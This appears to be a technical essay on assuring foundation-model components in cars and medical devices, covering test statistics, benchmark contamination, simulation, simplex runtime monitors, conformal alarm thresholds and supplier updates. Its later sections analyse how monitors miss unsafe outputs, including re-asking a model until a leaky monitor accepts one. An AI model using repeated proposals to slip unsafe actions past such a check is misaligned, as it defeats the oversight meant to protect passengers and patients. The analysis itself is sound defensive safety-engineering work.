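The carmaker cannot use this record as evidence about the speed model. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the robotaxis drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. The record also describes the performance of a whole vehicle with its own sensors and software, and it combines results from every version of that software the fleet has used.

More importantly, Waymo gathered most of these miles after it began carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to demonstrate safety before release, and nothing since has contradicted them. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could set a less strict requirement for when a system first enters service. They describe this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they object to engineers overstating the technical evidence to avoid making it.

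### Tests that the model has seen before

At the March 2026 meeting in Japan that Zheng and colleagues organised, one speaker said that foundation models call for statistical analysis rather than yes-or-no proofs, and listed how to derive the bounds among the open questions. The algebra is old, but the 3/p rule is hard to apply because the tests must be new to the model, independent of one another and typical of its use.

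Public benchmarks may fail the first condition. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCD-Bench, a benchmark of 5,043 questions about 824 street scenes. The pictures come from the existing driving datasets nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo's. A company that trains a model on a large share of the internet may well have included some of these pictures, and a later model may also have trained on the benchmark's questions. Training on a picture matters less than training on the answer, but either can raise the model's score above what it would achieve on a new street.

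Suppose the speed model passes 3,000 tests, but its training data included the answers to 1,200 of them, so it would have passed those anyway. Only the other 1,800 results count as evidence, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. The carmaker could make this correction only if the supplier told it which test items were in the training data. It is safer to photograph new streets after the supplier has finished training and keep the pictures private.

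Robotics has a milder version of the problem. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists LIBERO, a structured set of tabletop benchmark tasks, among the key datasets that developers use to tune robot models. This is legitimate if the developers keep the test runs separate. But the robot has still practised on the same kind of table, so a high score is weak evidence of how it will perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

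### Paraphrases, changing use and updates

Foundation models also make it easy to produce tests that are nearly the same. Suppose the carmaker takes 300 passenger requests and has a language model write ten versions of each. That gives 3,000 tests, but if the car misunderstands one version of a request, it will probably misunderstand other versions of it too.

Let each group contain m tests, and let ρ be the correlation between any two results in a group, with 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones. The variance of a group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of them ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent tests, the variance therefore grows by the factor

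1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 3,000 tests carry about as much information as 3,000/5.5 ≈ 545 independent ones. A perfect score would then rule out only failure rates above 0.55%. To rule out rates above 0.1% again, the carmaker would need 16,500 tests in groups of ten, or 3,000 unrelated requests. For a run without failures, 545 is the worst case, and the tests can carry more information at the same correlation, depending on how failures cluster. SCD-Bench has about six questions per picture, so at the same correlation its 5,043 questions would carry as much information as about 1,400 independent ones.

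The pattern of use matters just as much. Suppose roadworks make up 1% of the test scenes, and the speed model fails in 2% of those and in 0.01% of all others. Its overall failure rate in the test is about 0.03%. In a city that is replacing its water mains, roadworks might make up 5% of the driving, and the same model's failure rate would be about 0.11%, almost four times as high.

If the carmaker knows the failure rate for each kind of scene and how common each kind is, it can correct for this by reweighting the results. But it needs a separate sample for each kind, perhaps 3,000 scenes of roadworks alone. For spoken instructions, nobody knows before release what passengers will ask for, and their requests will change as they learn which phrases work. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another,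 because they had no way to compare how demanding the two were. For the same reason, the carmaker cannot use tests with passengers in one city to predict reliability with passengers in another.

Old test results may no longer count after an update. According to Littlewood and Strigini, there is no upper limit on the damage a bad repair could do, and the only way they see to gain confidence in one is to run the software again for a long time without a failure. For a foundation model, the count of failure-free tests should therefore restart at zero after each update, whether the carmaker or its supplier made it. The old scenes are also less useful the second time. If the developers used failures from the last round to guide retraining, the test set has in effect become training data. A carmaker that updates every month would need 36,000 new scenes a year to keep making the same modest claim.

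The carmaker can save some of that work by comparing versions. If the old and new models give the same answer in 3,000 fresh scenes, it can say with 95% confidence that they differ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes, and no expert has to judge the answers. The old evidence then applies to the new model, with an allowance of 0.1 percentage points for scenes where the two differ. This works only for small updates, because a model that has improved in many scenes will also give different answers in them.

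### Deciding whether an answer is right

Every test needs an oracle, which is software engineers' term for a way to decide whether the output is correct. A timer is enough for the antilock brakes, but a car's speed past a school is harder to judge because 25 km/h and 35 km/h may both be acceptable. Butler and Finelli warned that even for conventional software, checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

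A comparison with experienced drivers allows for this, but it is slow. If ten drivers each spend a minute on each of 3,000 scenes, that takes 500 hours, which is affordable once but expensive to repeat every month. Developers therefore often have another model judge instead. In SCD-Bench, a language model sorts each reply into "safe", "weakly safe" or "unsafe", and Zhang and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 99.74% of the time.

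That rate is high partly because the task is fairly easy. Most of the questions contain a false statement or a bad command, and the judge has to decide whether the reply accepted or rejected it. Choosing between 25 and 35 km/h would be harder. Even 99.74% agreement means 2.6 disagreements per 1,000 answers, and the carmaker is trying to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

Overall agreement is also the wrong measure when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a judge that approves everything will agree with the experts 99.9% of the time and never find a failure. The carmaker needs to know s, the share of dangerous answers that the judge catches. If the judge raises no alarm in n tests, the bound on the failure rate is 3/(ns) instead of 3/n. With a judge that catches 60% of dangerous answers, the carmaker needs 5,000 tests to get the same bound as 3,000 tests with a judge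 that catches them all.

Measuring s requires answers that experts have already found to be dangerous. By the same arithmetic, a judge would have to catch all of about 60 such answers to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95%. A good model may not produce 60 dangerous answers in a year, so engineers would have to write some, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A judge trained on much the same pictures and text as the speed model may also miss what that model misses.

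A test oracle that marks answers only as right or wrong gives every mistake the same weight. Zheng and colleagues describe a talk on image classifiers for medical diagnosis whose speaker found that higher accuracy does not always mean lower risk. For example, a program that raises three false alarms in 100 scans is less accurate than one that misses a single tumour, but most patients would prefer the first.

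### Simulating rare events

If dangerous situations are rare, engineers can create them more often in a simulator and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x on real roads and Q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each simulated trip gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trips divided by the total number of simulated trips.

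Suppose a half-hidden roadworks sign appears on one real trip in 10,000. The engineers put one into half of the simulated trips, so each of those gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 simulated trips, about 5,000 have the sign, and the car fails on 20 of them. The estimate is

20 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in 2.5 million trips. With only 20 failures, chance alone could make this wrong by about 45% in either direction. Without the method, the engineers would have had to simulate 50 million trips to see as many failures.

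The saving applies only to failures that involve a half-hidden sign. The other 5,000 trips had no such sign and no failure, and by the 3/p rule they show only that trips like them fail less than 0.06% of the time, a bound 1,500 times larger than the estimate. The result also depends on knowing how common half-hidden signs are. If they are ten times as common as assumed, the failures that involve them are also ten times as common as estimated.

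Testers can also simulate ordinary traffic and watch for hazards that nobody thought of. *TeraSim* (2025) describes such a test of the planner from Autoware, an open-source self-driving system that is not a foundation model. In about 6,000 simulated episodes, which took 936 hours to run, the planner crashed once every 240 miles on average. *TeraSim* puts this at about 2,000 times the crash rate of an average human driver.

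Such a run is good for finding failures. The ratio of 2,000 is harder to interpret, because the crashes happened in simulated traffic while the human rate comes from real driving. The planner may be very bad, or the simulated drivers may behave worse than real ones. Running a realistic model of a human driver in the same simulated traffic would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also gave the planner perfect information about the traffic lights and surrounding vehicles. That is a sensible way to test a planner, but the speed model's main task is to work out from pictures what is around the car. Testing it in simulation would require rendered images, which differ from photographs in ways that might affect the result. The model could fail because the simulated rain looks wrong, or pass because the simulated cones are cleaner than real ones.

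To measure the gap, the carmaker could rebuild 300 recorded streets in the simulator and compare the model's answers on the real and simulated versions. If all 300 pairs agreed, the 3/p rule would still allow disagreement in up to 1% of streets. An estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ from the same simulator would then be far more precise than the check on the simulator itself. Li and colleagues list transfer from simulation to reality as a direction for future research on vision-language-action models.

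Simulators have one clear advantage over a set of photographs, because in a simulator the model's answers affect what happens next. Li and colleagues warn that errors build up over a series of actions, so one mistake in perception can spoil every later action. Even without this effect, small error rates add up. The speed model gives 600 answers in ten minutes. If each is right with probability 99.9% and the errors are independent, the model has only a 55% chance of getting through the ten minutes without a mistake.

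### What published evaluations can support

SCD-Bench covers four kinds of problem: ambiguous or contradictory commands, malicious commands, false statements about the scene, and ethical dilemmas. For example, someone tells the model that the road ahead is open and free of construction when the picture shows otherwise, and the safe response is to reject the claim. Other models drafted the questions, and specialists in autonomous driving checked them. Zhang and colleagues found that the open models they tested, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, had safety rates below 60, well below that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The smallest, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, did worst, which is a problem because a car needs a model that answers quickly and smaller models tend to be faster.

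Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The low scores were good evidence that the models of the time were unfit to take commands in a car, but a high score would be much weaker evidence that a model is fit to do so. The researchers favoured pictures with many objects and wrote the bad commands on purpose, so the percentages do not measure how often a model would fail in an hour of normal driving. The benchmark also scores only a model's written answers and does not test how a car would move in response.

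SimLingo drove a simulated car and failed on about 72 of its 220 routes. If the routes were a random sample, the true failure rate on routes of this kind would lie between about 27% and 39%. That range is narrow enough to compare SimLingo with other models and to conclude that it was not ready for a road. We can infer little about ordinary driving from this result, because the benchmark puts a difficult situation in each 150-metre route.

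The 30 spoken commands in the Talk2Drive test were enough to show that certain failures can happen, but passing all 30 would be very weak evidence that a system was safe.

The table uses the zero-failure bound to compare the three studies. It gives the highest failure rate that each study could not have ruled out even if a model had passed every test. For SCD-Bench, it counts pictures instead of questions because answers about the same picture may be correlated.

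| Evaluation | Separate cases | Failure rate still possible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| SCD-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 824 pictures | 0.36% per picture |
| SimLingo (Renz and colleagues) | 220 simulated routes | 1.4% per route |
| Talk2Drive (Feakins and colleagues) | 30 spoken commands | 9.5% per command |

For SimLingo, a 1.4% chance of failure per route would mean a failure about every 11 kilometres. These are also the most favourable readings, since they assume the test cases are independent, new to the model and typical of its use.

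## Limiting and monitoring the model while it runs

The carmaker is unlikely to show by testing alone that the speed model is safe enough. It may not have to if a simpler component can catch the model's dangerous answers before the car acts on them. The engineers can write a specification for that component, so they would have to validate it but could leave the model largely unexplained.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends this strategy and illustrates it with a drone under AI control that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can measure the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over and turn it back. The distance needed for this can be calculated without knowing how the AI works. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second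 squared and the takeover needs half a second, it travels 50 metres before it stops, so the guidance system has to take over at least 50 metres from the boundary.

A car is harder to guard because its safety depends on what is around it. A checker can apply the laws of braking perfectly and still have the wrong positions for people nearby, and so far only machine learning is good at locating people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her successively as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle. With each change it lost track of where she was heading. Even a perfect braking rule would have had to rely on this unstable information. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Uber's way of combining sensors was particularly poor and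 that better ones are now in use, though nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

### The simplex arrangement

Engineers often build such a checker as a simplex architecture, which has three parts according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). One is a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety. Another is a simple, safe controller, and the third is a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the arrangement to try out new controllers on critical systems. Zheng and colleagues want to use it for foundation models, and describe it as separating capability from authority: the model can propose anything, but the car carries out a proposal only while the monitor's conditions hold. (UpDoc, a medical product, similarly separates conversation from dosing.)

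For the speed model, it could work like this:

1. The model returns a maximum speed of 70 km/h.
2. The monitor calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop within the clear road that a radar measures ahead.
3. If 70 is no higher than that, the vehicle controller applies it.
4. If 70 is higher, the monitor either lowers the number to the permitted speed, which is called shielding, or switches to the fallback, which brakes gently and keeps the car in its lane.

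The car needs about 37 metres to stop from 70 km/h, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking. The monitor permits 70 km/h whenever the radar shows at least 37 metres of clear road. Engineers can specify, code and test this rule like any other part of the brakes.

The monitor would not have saved the worker. The lane past the roadworks is clear until the worker steps out 20 metres ahead, so the monitor permits 70 until it is too late to stop. The engineers could have the monitor assume that any object within two metres of the lane might move into it, but then the car would crawl past every parked van and lamp post. The monitor would itself need machine learning to tell a worker from a lamp post. Existing emergency brakes have similar gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which these systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions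 but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for backups that use different algorithms or sensors. A second copy of the speed model could not serve as the fallback, because it would share the first one's errors. The fallback also has to work with what a real car can measure. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a simplex arrangement around a vision-language-action driving model in the CARLA simulator. Its fallback is a rule-based planner with a detailed map and the true position of every other road user. That is reasonable for an experiment, but no car on a road has such information.

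### Missed hazards and false alarms

Suppose the speed model gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 decisions and the monitor misses one hazard in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected unsafe answer in 100,000 decisions, or about one every 28 hours of driving. This is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning the monitor is no more likely to miss a hazard when the model has missed it too.

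Fog or low sun can affect both the model and the monitor. Suppose 2 scenes in 1,000 are hard to see. The model is wrong in 40% of these and 0.02% of the rest, so its average is still one in 1,000. The monitor misses half the hazards in the hard scenes and 0.9% in the rest, so its average is still one in 100. Both fail in 0.002 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0004 of all scenes, almost all of them hard ones. That is one in 2,500, or more than one an hour. It is 40 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two averages.

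Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that two such systems fail independently, for much the same reason that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. But they think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent. For instance, the carmaker could collect scenes that the model gets wrong and measure the monitor's miss rate on those alone, which is the rate to use in the multiplication.

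The monitor must also avoid false alarms. If it checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, the car will brake for no reason 360 times an hour. To reduce this to once in 100 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 3.6 million checks. The engineers could require five alarms in a row before the car brakes. That would cut the rate to one in ten billion if the errors were independent, but a shadow that causes a false alarm in one image will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. In a real emergency, waiting for the four extra alarms would also delay braking by 0.4 seconds, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time.

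### Asking the model again

Foundation models make another mistake easy. When the monitor rejects an answer, the software can simply ask for a new one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show what this does to a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If every proposal is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. Nobody has to be trying to get past the monitor for this to happen. (If the monitor would make the same error on every proposal, trying again adds no risk.)

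Their remedy is for the monitor to work out the full set of safe actions before it receives any proposal. The radar rule does this by calculating one maximum speed. If that speed is right, the monitor will reject a proposal of 70 even if the model makes it fifty times. Wan and colleagues prove that the bound on risk holds for any model, provided the model has no other route to the controls and engineers have separately established that the fallback is safe. The bound adds up the monitor's risk at each decision, so a one-in-a-million risk of a wrong limit per decision comes to 0.36% over an hour of 3,600 decisions, plus whatever risk remains in the fallback.

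They also prove a limit on what any monitor can do. Take two situations that require different decisions, such as the same street with and without workers hidden behind a van. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits something unsafe, β the chance that it blocks something safe and useful, and δ how well its information separates the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

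α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the sensors give identical readings on both streets, δ is 0. A monitor that permits 70 on the empty street 95% of the time will then permit it at least 95% of the time on the street with workers behind the van. Better software cannot change this, but a map of current roadworks could, because it adds information.

### When there is no safe fallback

The simplex arrangement needs a fallback that is safe at the moment of the switch. A car can usually slow down and stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing creates a new hazard. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and stopping a drug pump can harm a patient who depends on the drug.

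Even a good fallback works only if it starts early enough. Wan and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if the fallback would still be possible afterwards. Once the worker is 20 metres away and the car is doing 70, braking can't prevent the collision, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

If nobody can build a fallback for some situations, the carmaker can keep the car out of them, for example by allowing the system only on roads with a hard shoulder. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, which also removes most of the need for AI perception. Otherwise a person has to take over. Adelard expects human takeover to be the usual recovery strategy in nuclear plants, because a conventional system that could do the AI's job would probably have made the AI unnecessary.

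### Several monitors, several layers

One monitor rarely covers everything, and Adelard distinguishes three types. An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the operational design domain, such as whether the street is lit well enough. A health monitor checks the model's internal numbers for signs of trouble, and a behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed limits. The health monitor is the weakest because it is usually part of the model or relies on the model's outputs. Adelard also warns against treating a model's "confidence value" as a probability or using it to calculate reliability.

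The limits have to keep the operational envelope, meaning the conditions of normal use, inside two regions that Adelard describes. In the safe region the system cannot cause harm, and in the effective region its developers know that it performs well. For the speed model, driving at 20 km/h in thick fog might be safe but outside the effective region, because the developers have no tests in fog. Driving at 80 km/h on a dry, empty road might be inside both. The effective region is harder to draw, because a model can fail on isolated cases well inside it. Tight limits also reduce the benefit of using a model. Adelard observes that even a random number generator would pass a check that every output is within safe bounds.

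AI developers often use the word "guardrails" for all measures that limit or monitor a model while it runs. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) discusses whether that idea is over-simplistic and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. One is to use layers of protection, each of which should be able to stop an accident when the layers before it have failed. Engineers have to state what each layer does and what could defeat several together. Nuclear plants, for example, have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe envelope while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest reliability target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

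Bloomfield and Rushby propose something similar for cars. In their example, the main AI system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system would register an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second AI system, which treats all objects as obstructions, can change lanes before the emergency system brakes. The overall safety claim does not depend on the second AI system, so engineers can use it without proving much about it. The emergency system still has to detect every hazard that matters, which remains difficult on a road.

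A hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by how much they depend on people or systems behaving correctly. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard, then to replace it with a lesser one, then to add protective equipment to the machine, and lastly to rely on instructions and training. For the roadworks, the carmaker's options, in the same order, could be to route the car around them, replace the model's answer with a fixed 30 km/h wherever a map shows roadworks, add automatic braking, or tell the driver to watch out. An instruction in the prompt to be careful near workers belongs near the bottom of this list, although people might call both it and automatic braking guardrails.

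### VLM-CASE: a model that adjusts the limits

Fixed limits also can't suit every road condition, because limits set for dry asphalt are unsafe on snow and limits set for ice make a car uselessly slow in summer. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to adjust the limits. Every two seconds, a tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL receives an image from the front camera and returns four labels: the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, day or night, and how well artificial light helps at night. It returns labels because such models are less reliable with precise numbers.

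Ordinary software turns the labels into limits. A table gives each surface a grip value μ, which is 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The car's acceleration along the road, aₓ, and across it, a_y, must then satisfy

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Braking and steering share the same grip, so a car that is braking hard has little left for a bend. At 70 km/h, the shortest possible braking distance is about 24 metres with μ at 0.8 and 96 metres with μ at 0.2. The other three labels produce a visibility score, and the required following distance grows as the score falls. A conventional controller chooses the steering and braking within these limits 20 times a second, so it never has to wait for the model.

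Yang and colleagues ran 66 scenarios three times each in the CARLA simulator. In the hardest group, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop. A run counted as a success if the test car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night | All 54 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same limits, fixed at dry-road values | 100% | 94.4% | 50.0% | 81.5% |
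| Model tunes speed and distance, no adaptive limits | 100% | 77.8% | 50.0% | 75.9% |
| Basic controller | 100% | 50.0% | 5.6% | 51.9% |

The third row is closest to the carmaker's design. That controller kept a generous distance from the car ahead, but it did not calculate grip and took bends on snow too fast. With no car ahead, VLM-CASE completed all 18 snow runs by slowing to an average of 44 km/h, while the version with fixed limits completed six.

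These results strongly support the idea of adjusting limits, but they are weaker evidence of safety. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.4% after 54 successes out of 54, or about 15% if the three repeats of each scenario were nearly identical. The labels also cover only conditions the researchers set up in the simulator, so there is no label for black ice.

The limits now depend on the model as well. Before tuning, the model got all four labels right in only 42.5% of test images. Tuning raised this to 98.3%, but the model still got the surface wrong in 0.57% of images. At 1,800 images an hour, it would mislabel the surface about ten times an hour, though real errors would probably come in clusters. If the model labels snow as dry, the limits return to their dry-road values, and the version fixed at those values failed in half of its snow runs. No label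 can loosen the limits beyond their dry-road, clear-day values, which restricts the harm a wrong label can do. The carmaker could do the same by letting a model tighten conventional limits but never relax them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

VLM-CASE has no label for a scene that fits none of its categories. Many developers want a monitor that raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. One method measures how far the model's internal representation of a new scene is from those of familiar scenes. Another trains several slightly different copies of the model and measures how much they disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement to detect failures of vision-language-action models and similar robot models, with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points above that of existing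 methods.

However, Römer and colleagues note that for modern general-purpose robot models, an unfamiliar input is not by itself a reliable sign of failure. The speed model might correctly slow down for a carnival float even if the float is unlike anything in the 40,000 road scenes. Conversely, the model is badly wrong about the half-hidden sign, although the street is ordinary. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the proposed actions are unusually uncertain. This avoids some false alarms but misses failures that meet only one of these conditions.

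Adelard advises against relying heavily, for now, on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. These monitors depend on the training data having the same distribution as the inputs in use, and some also reduce the model's accuracy. Monitoring the speed model is harder still because the carmaker can compare a new scene only with its own 40,000 scenes, not with the billions of pictures used in pretraining.

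### Setting the alarm threshold

Every such detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Split conformal prediction is a popular way to set this threshold because it guarantees a limit on false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. It is called "split" because the developer sets aside calibration cases that were not used to train the detector.

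Suppose the carmaker records 999 drives on which nothing went wrong and notes the highest score that the detector reached in each. It wants a false alarm on at most 1% of good drives, so α = 0.01. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nine of the 999 drives scored higher than this.

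The guarantee assumes that the next good drive is comparable to the other 999. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, a 10 in 1,000 chance. The method also works with few cases, but a 5% limit needs at least 19, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score.

The 1% applies to each drive because the carmaker calibrated on the highest score of each drive. If it had calibrated on single images, the 1% would apply to each image, and at ten images a second there would again be 360 false alarms an hour.

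The 1% is an average over comparable drives. If a tenth of the drives are at night, the rate could be 5.5% at night and 0.5% by day, and the guarantee would still hold. It is also an average over the calibration sets the carmaker might have collected. With a particular set of 999 drives, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The guarantee no longer applies if conditions change. For example, a threshold set using summer drives has no guarantee in November, because a November drive is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Adding new calibration cases may not be enough to repair the detector. On one real robot arm, Rajaprakash and colleagues raised their detector's F1 score only from 0.41 to 0.45 by adding altered scenes and instructions to the calibration data. Adding them to the detector's training data raised it to 0.58, which suggests that the detector's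 scores were a larger problem than its threshold.

Most importantly, the guarantee limits false alarms on good drives but not missed failures. A detector that returned random numbers would satisfy it. To guarantee a detection rate in the same way, the carmaker would need a representative sample of failures, but it cannot collect examples of failures nobody has thought of.

### A failure detector with published rates

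Detection rates therefore have to come from experiments. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a detector for robots that practise surgical tasks such as picking up a needle or pulling back tissue. It learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change after each movement, and raises an alarm when the actual change does not match. The researchers set the thresholds by split conformal prediction on successful runs. They tested it on 20 kinds of failure, including a dropped ring and blood on the camera.

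With the wrist camera, the main version of the detector caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. When the detector was trained with four different random seeds, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%, which are a fairer guide to what another team would get. At those rates, if one run in 100 fails, 1,000 runs would produce about nine correct alarms and 47 false ones, so roughly five in six of the alarms a surgeon received would be false.

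Huang and colleagues trained a separate robot controller for each task on top of a pretrained image encoder called DINOv2, so the controllers were not general-purpose foundation models. The detector uses the same encoder. This is efficient, but an image that the encoder represents badly can make the controller and the detector fail together. Another limitation is that the researchers induced 230 of the failures, while 90 occurred naturally.

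An alarm also has to come in time. The detector raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, counting only the failures it detected. A robot arm may do little harm in a second, but a car at 70 km/h covers 19 metres. Many studies cannot report this delay because their data labels only whole runs as successes or failures. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through robot videos frame by frame and marked when each robot first clearly went wrong, for example by missing an object or getting stuck, so they could compare each alarm with that moment.

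### Human supervision

If the monitors miss an error, a person may still catch it. Adelard describes three levels of human involvement. With a person in command, the AI acts only on request. A person in the loop approves its key decisions, and a person on the loop watches and intervenes when necessary. Adelard considers having a person in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but unsuitable where decisions are fast. The driver of the carmaker's car, for example, cannot approve a new speed every second and can at best watch.

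The driver's time to react depends on when the error becomes visible. To pass the workers at 30 km/h, the car should start braking gently 77 metres before it reaches them. Until then, the driver cannot tell whether it will slow down. With firm braking, slowing from 70 to 30 km/h takes 22 metres, so the driver has to start braking within the next 55 metres. At 70 km/h, that leaves 2.8 seconds to notice that the car has not slowed, conclude that it is not going to, and press the pedal. An attentive driver might well manage it, but one who has watched the car slow down correctly at the last 200 roadworks is likely to wait a little longer. The Uber car in Arizona had an operator on board to watch the road, and US crash investigators concluded that she failed to do so because her phone distracted her.

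When a model gives advice, the user often has plenty of time to check it but sees no sign that anything is wrong. A summary of a patient's record that leaves out an allergy reads as smoothly as a complete one, and the doctor will find the omission only by opening the record. Adelard warns that people have difficulty telling a wrong but highly plausible output from a correct one. Whether they suspect a problem depends greatly on their experience, and Adelard recommends more research on what operators need to detect AI errors.

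The carmaker can make the driver's task easier by showing the model's planned actions earlier. If the dashboard displays the planned speed for the roadworks from 150 metres away, a driver who glances at it and sees 70 has almost four more seconds to react.

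## Models supplied and updated by another company

The carmaker set its limits and alarm thresholds for one version of the speed model, and the supplier will eventually release another. If every car stores its own copy of the parameters, the model stays the same until the carmaker installs a new version. Many other products instead query a model on the supplier's servers, and the supplier can replace that model overnight.

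### What the buyer cannot see

A company that builds another company's foundation model into its own product usually knows little about the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of a recent FDA discussion paper, lists what device makers may be unable to see: the model's training, architecture, evaluation methods, limitations and updates.

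A carmaker that doesn't have the model's training data can't check whether the data has gaps or includes the carmaker's own test pictures. If the supplier's tuning rewarded short answers, the model may leave an allergy out of its summary of a patient's record. The supplier has probably also found many failures in its own tests, but it doesn't generally send customers a list of them.

Updates can affect more than the parameters. Hall Render notes that a supplier's model may determine when a device refuses to answer, which content it allows and how it formats its output. A stricter filter on pictures of blood might improve the supplier's chatbot, but it would disable a device that examines surgical wounds.

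### Rules for bought-in components

Medical device makers have long relied on operating systems and databases they did not write. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, as well as older software without adequate development records. A foundation model fits the first description and often the second.

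The standard does not require the maker to reconstruct the missing records. For all but the least hazardous software, the maker must state what it needs the item to do and treat the item's failures as possible causes of harm. The maker must also record the exact version, check the supplier's published list of known bugs, and have a procedure for evaluating upgrades.

ISO 26262 has a different arrangement for car parts, called the safety element out of context. Under it, a chip supplier may develop a safety-related part without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, develops the part to meet them, and gives the assumptions to the carmaker, who checks them against the real car. If the supplier assumed that another circuit would restart a frozen chip within 10 milliseconds and the car has no such circuit, somebody has to change the car or the chip,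 or show that the difference is harmless.

The SOUP rules transfer fairly well because they never required anyone to see inside the part. The carmaker can record a version number, treat a wrong speed as a possible cause of a collision and put a monitor around the model. The bug list is less useful. An entry for a database might be "sorts dates before 1900 wrongly", and a maker can check whether its device uses such dates. The equivalent for a model would be "sometimes misreads half-hidden signs", without specifying the signs affected. The rules also rely on a version number identifying fixed behaviour, which it does for a file on the maker's own computer but not necessarily for a service.

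The safety element out of context approach fits foundation models poorly, because it needs a supplier that worked to safety requirements, even assumed ones. The speed model's supplier had no safety requirements for driving, but a list of its assumptions would still be useful. The supplier could list the image sizes, languages and prompt lengths it tested, and the integrator could compare them with those in its own system.

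### One update, from notice to rollback

The device and numbers in this example are invented. After an operation, patients photograph the wound at home and type how they feel. A foundation model on the supplier's servers sorts each case into "healing normally" or "see a nurse today".

The maker first pins the model version, so its software always requests one dated version rather than the latest. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, advises makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now. Under the contract in this case, the supplier must give 90 days' notice before shutting a version down.

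A supplier may forget to announce a change even if the contract requires it to, so the maker sends the model the same 300 stored cases every night and compares the answers with earlier ones. Innolitics proposed nightly tests of this kind to the FDA in 2024 and asked whether they would be sufficient. If a hidden change alters 1% of answers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will differ, but if it alters 0.1%, the chance is only 26%. With sampling on, a few answers differ every night even if the model hasn't changed, so the maker must also know how many differences are normal.

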